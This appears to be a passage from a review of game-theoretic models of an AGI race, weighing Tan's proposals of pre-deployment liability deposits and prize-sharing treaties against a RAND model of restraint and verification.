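Here C is a country's yearly return when both are careful, and F is its return if it accelerates alone. In the example with c at 10, the second bracket is 24 − 10, or 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, being careful has to bring in at least 1.6 more a year than accelerating. At 50%, being careful has to bring in at least 14 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI approaches, and harder still if customers pay most for the newest models.

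Countries can also punish cheating by accelerating in response, and this threat deters cheating if they value future returns enough. They can do this only if they detect the cheating, so Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential. Tan agrees that monitoring would help early on, because a developer that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. Near the end, he expects monitoring to increase the danger, because a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. *Racing to the Precipice* also found that information could increase danger, but secrecy would leave each side guessing and make any agreement impossible to check.

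The models also differ on how a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster, could help. In the RAND model, it could persuade both governments that c is higher than they thought and make restraint stable. Tan expects it to have little effect on a race already underway unless it leads governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose. The RAND model seems more useful for governments planning the next few years, and Tan's for understanding what might happen if they fail to agree before somebody is ready to deploy.

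### Liability before deployment

Tan's first remedy is to make a developer post a large deposit with an independent custodian before it deploys AGI. Since nobody could collect compensation after human extinction, he wants the developer to lose the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster follows.

The deposit adds a cost that only the first developer pays, so it does not cancel out. In Tan's formula, the value that triggers the race becomes

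V = [I + (1 − π)D_private] / [(1 − 2S)π]

where D_private is the size of the deposit. To match the planner's choice when the winner takes everything, the deposit must equal 2D, the combined loss of both players. With D at 500, that is 1,000, or ten times the prize.

This formula does not quite fit the rule he proposes. It multiplies the deposit by the probability of a catastrophe, as though the developer lost the deposit only if the AGI turned out to be unsafe. If the developer loses it after any uncertified launch, a smaller deposit of 2(1 − π)D has the same effect. At a 20% risk, the deposit would be 200 instead of 1,000.

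No developer could deposit either amount against extinction. If humanity's loss is $82 quadrillion, the full deposit would be almost 700 years of world output, and Anthropic's $132 billion in cash would cover less than 1/600,000 of it. Tan acknowledges this and thinks deposits would work best for disasters that people survive. For example, a company of Anthropic's size could pay a $100 billion deposit against damage to power grids or financial systems, though with difficulty. He argues that such a deposit would also make extinction less likely, since the same faults in an AGI could cause either kind of disaster.

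The certificate would have to be reliable, however, and current tests cannot show that a superhuman system is safe. Liability would also have to apply to every serious competitor. If only North had to post a deposit, South could deploy first without one. And a state that expected AGI to give it lasting military dominance might be willing to forfeit even a very large deposit.

### Sharing the prize

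Governments could make losing the race less damaging, rather than making winning less attractive. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to sharing extremely large profits for the common good. Tan adapts the idea into a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the winner's gains.

With a prize of 100, a 20% risk and a deployment cost of 10, the loser would need about 44% of the prize before being first stopped being worthwhile. To delay deployment until the planner would approve it, the share would have to be

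S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

or about 48% if a catastrophe costs each player 500. As D increases, this approaches one half.

How much of the prize the winner would have to give away to remove the incentive to be first depends on who receives it. If the money went to the general public instead of the rival, the winner would have to give away 87.5%. A smaller share would be enough if it went to the rival, because the payment would make losing more attractive as well as making winning less attractive. But the public also bears the risk, and might reasonably object to an agreement that divided the gains between two AI companies.

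An equal split could instead make developers wait too long. The first to deploy would pay the cost of doing so and receive no more than its rival, so each might wait for the other even after AGI had become safe. Tan thinks deploying too late is better than deploying too early, because the losses from delay are finite and recoverable. That is true of delayed income, but some people would die waiting for medical advances.

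The larger difficulty is enforcement. Courts can make a company with huge profits honour a contract, but a state with overwhelming military power could refuse to pay. Prize-sharing is therefore least reliable in the winner-takes-all race for which Tan proposes it. Military dominance is also hard to share, because a country that gave half of it to a rival would no longer be dominant.

Companies already share some of the gains by investing in each other. Google develops its own AI and has invested in Anthropic, and The Korea Times lists Microsoft among the investors in Anthropic's latest private placement. Microsoft also owns 27% of OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK. Microsoft's shareholders would therefore gain something if either OpenAI or Anthropic succeeded, and have less reason to want either to rush. The United States and China have no comparable stake in each other's success.
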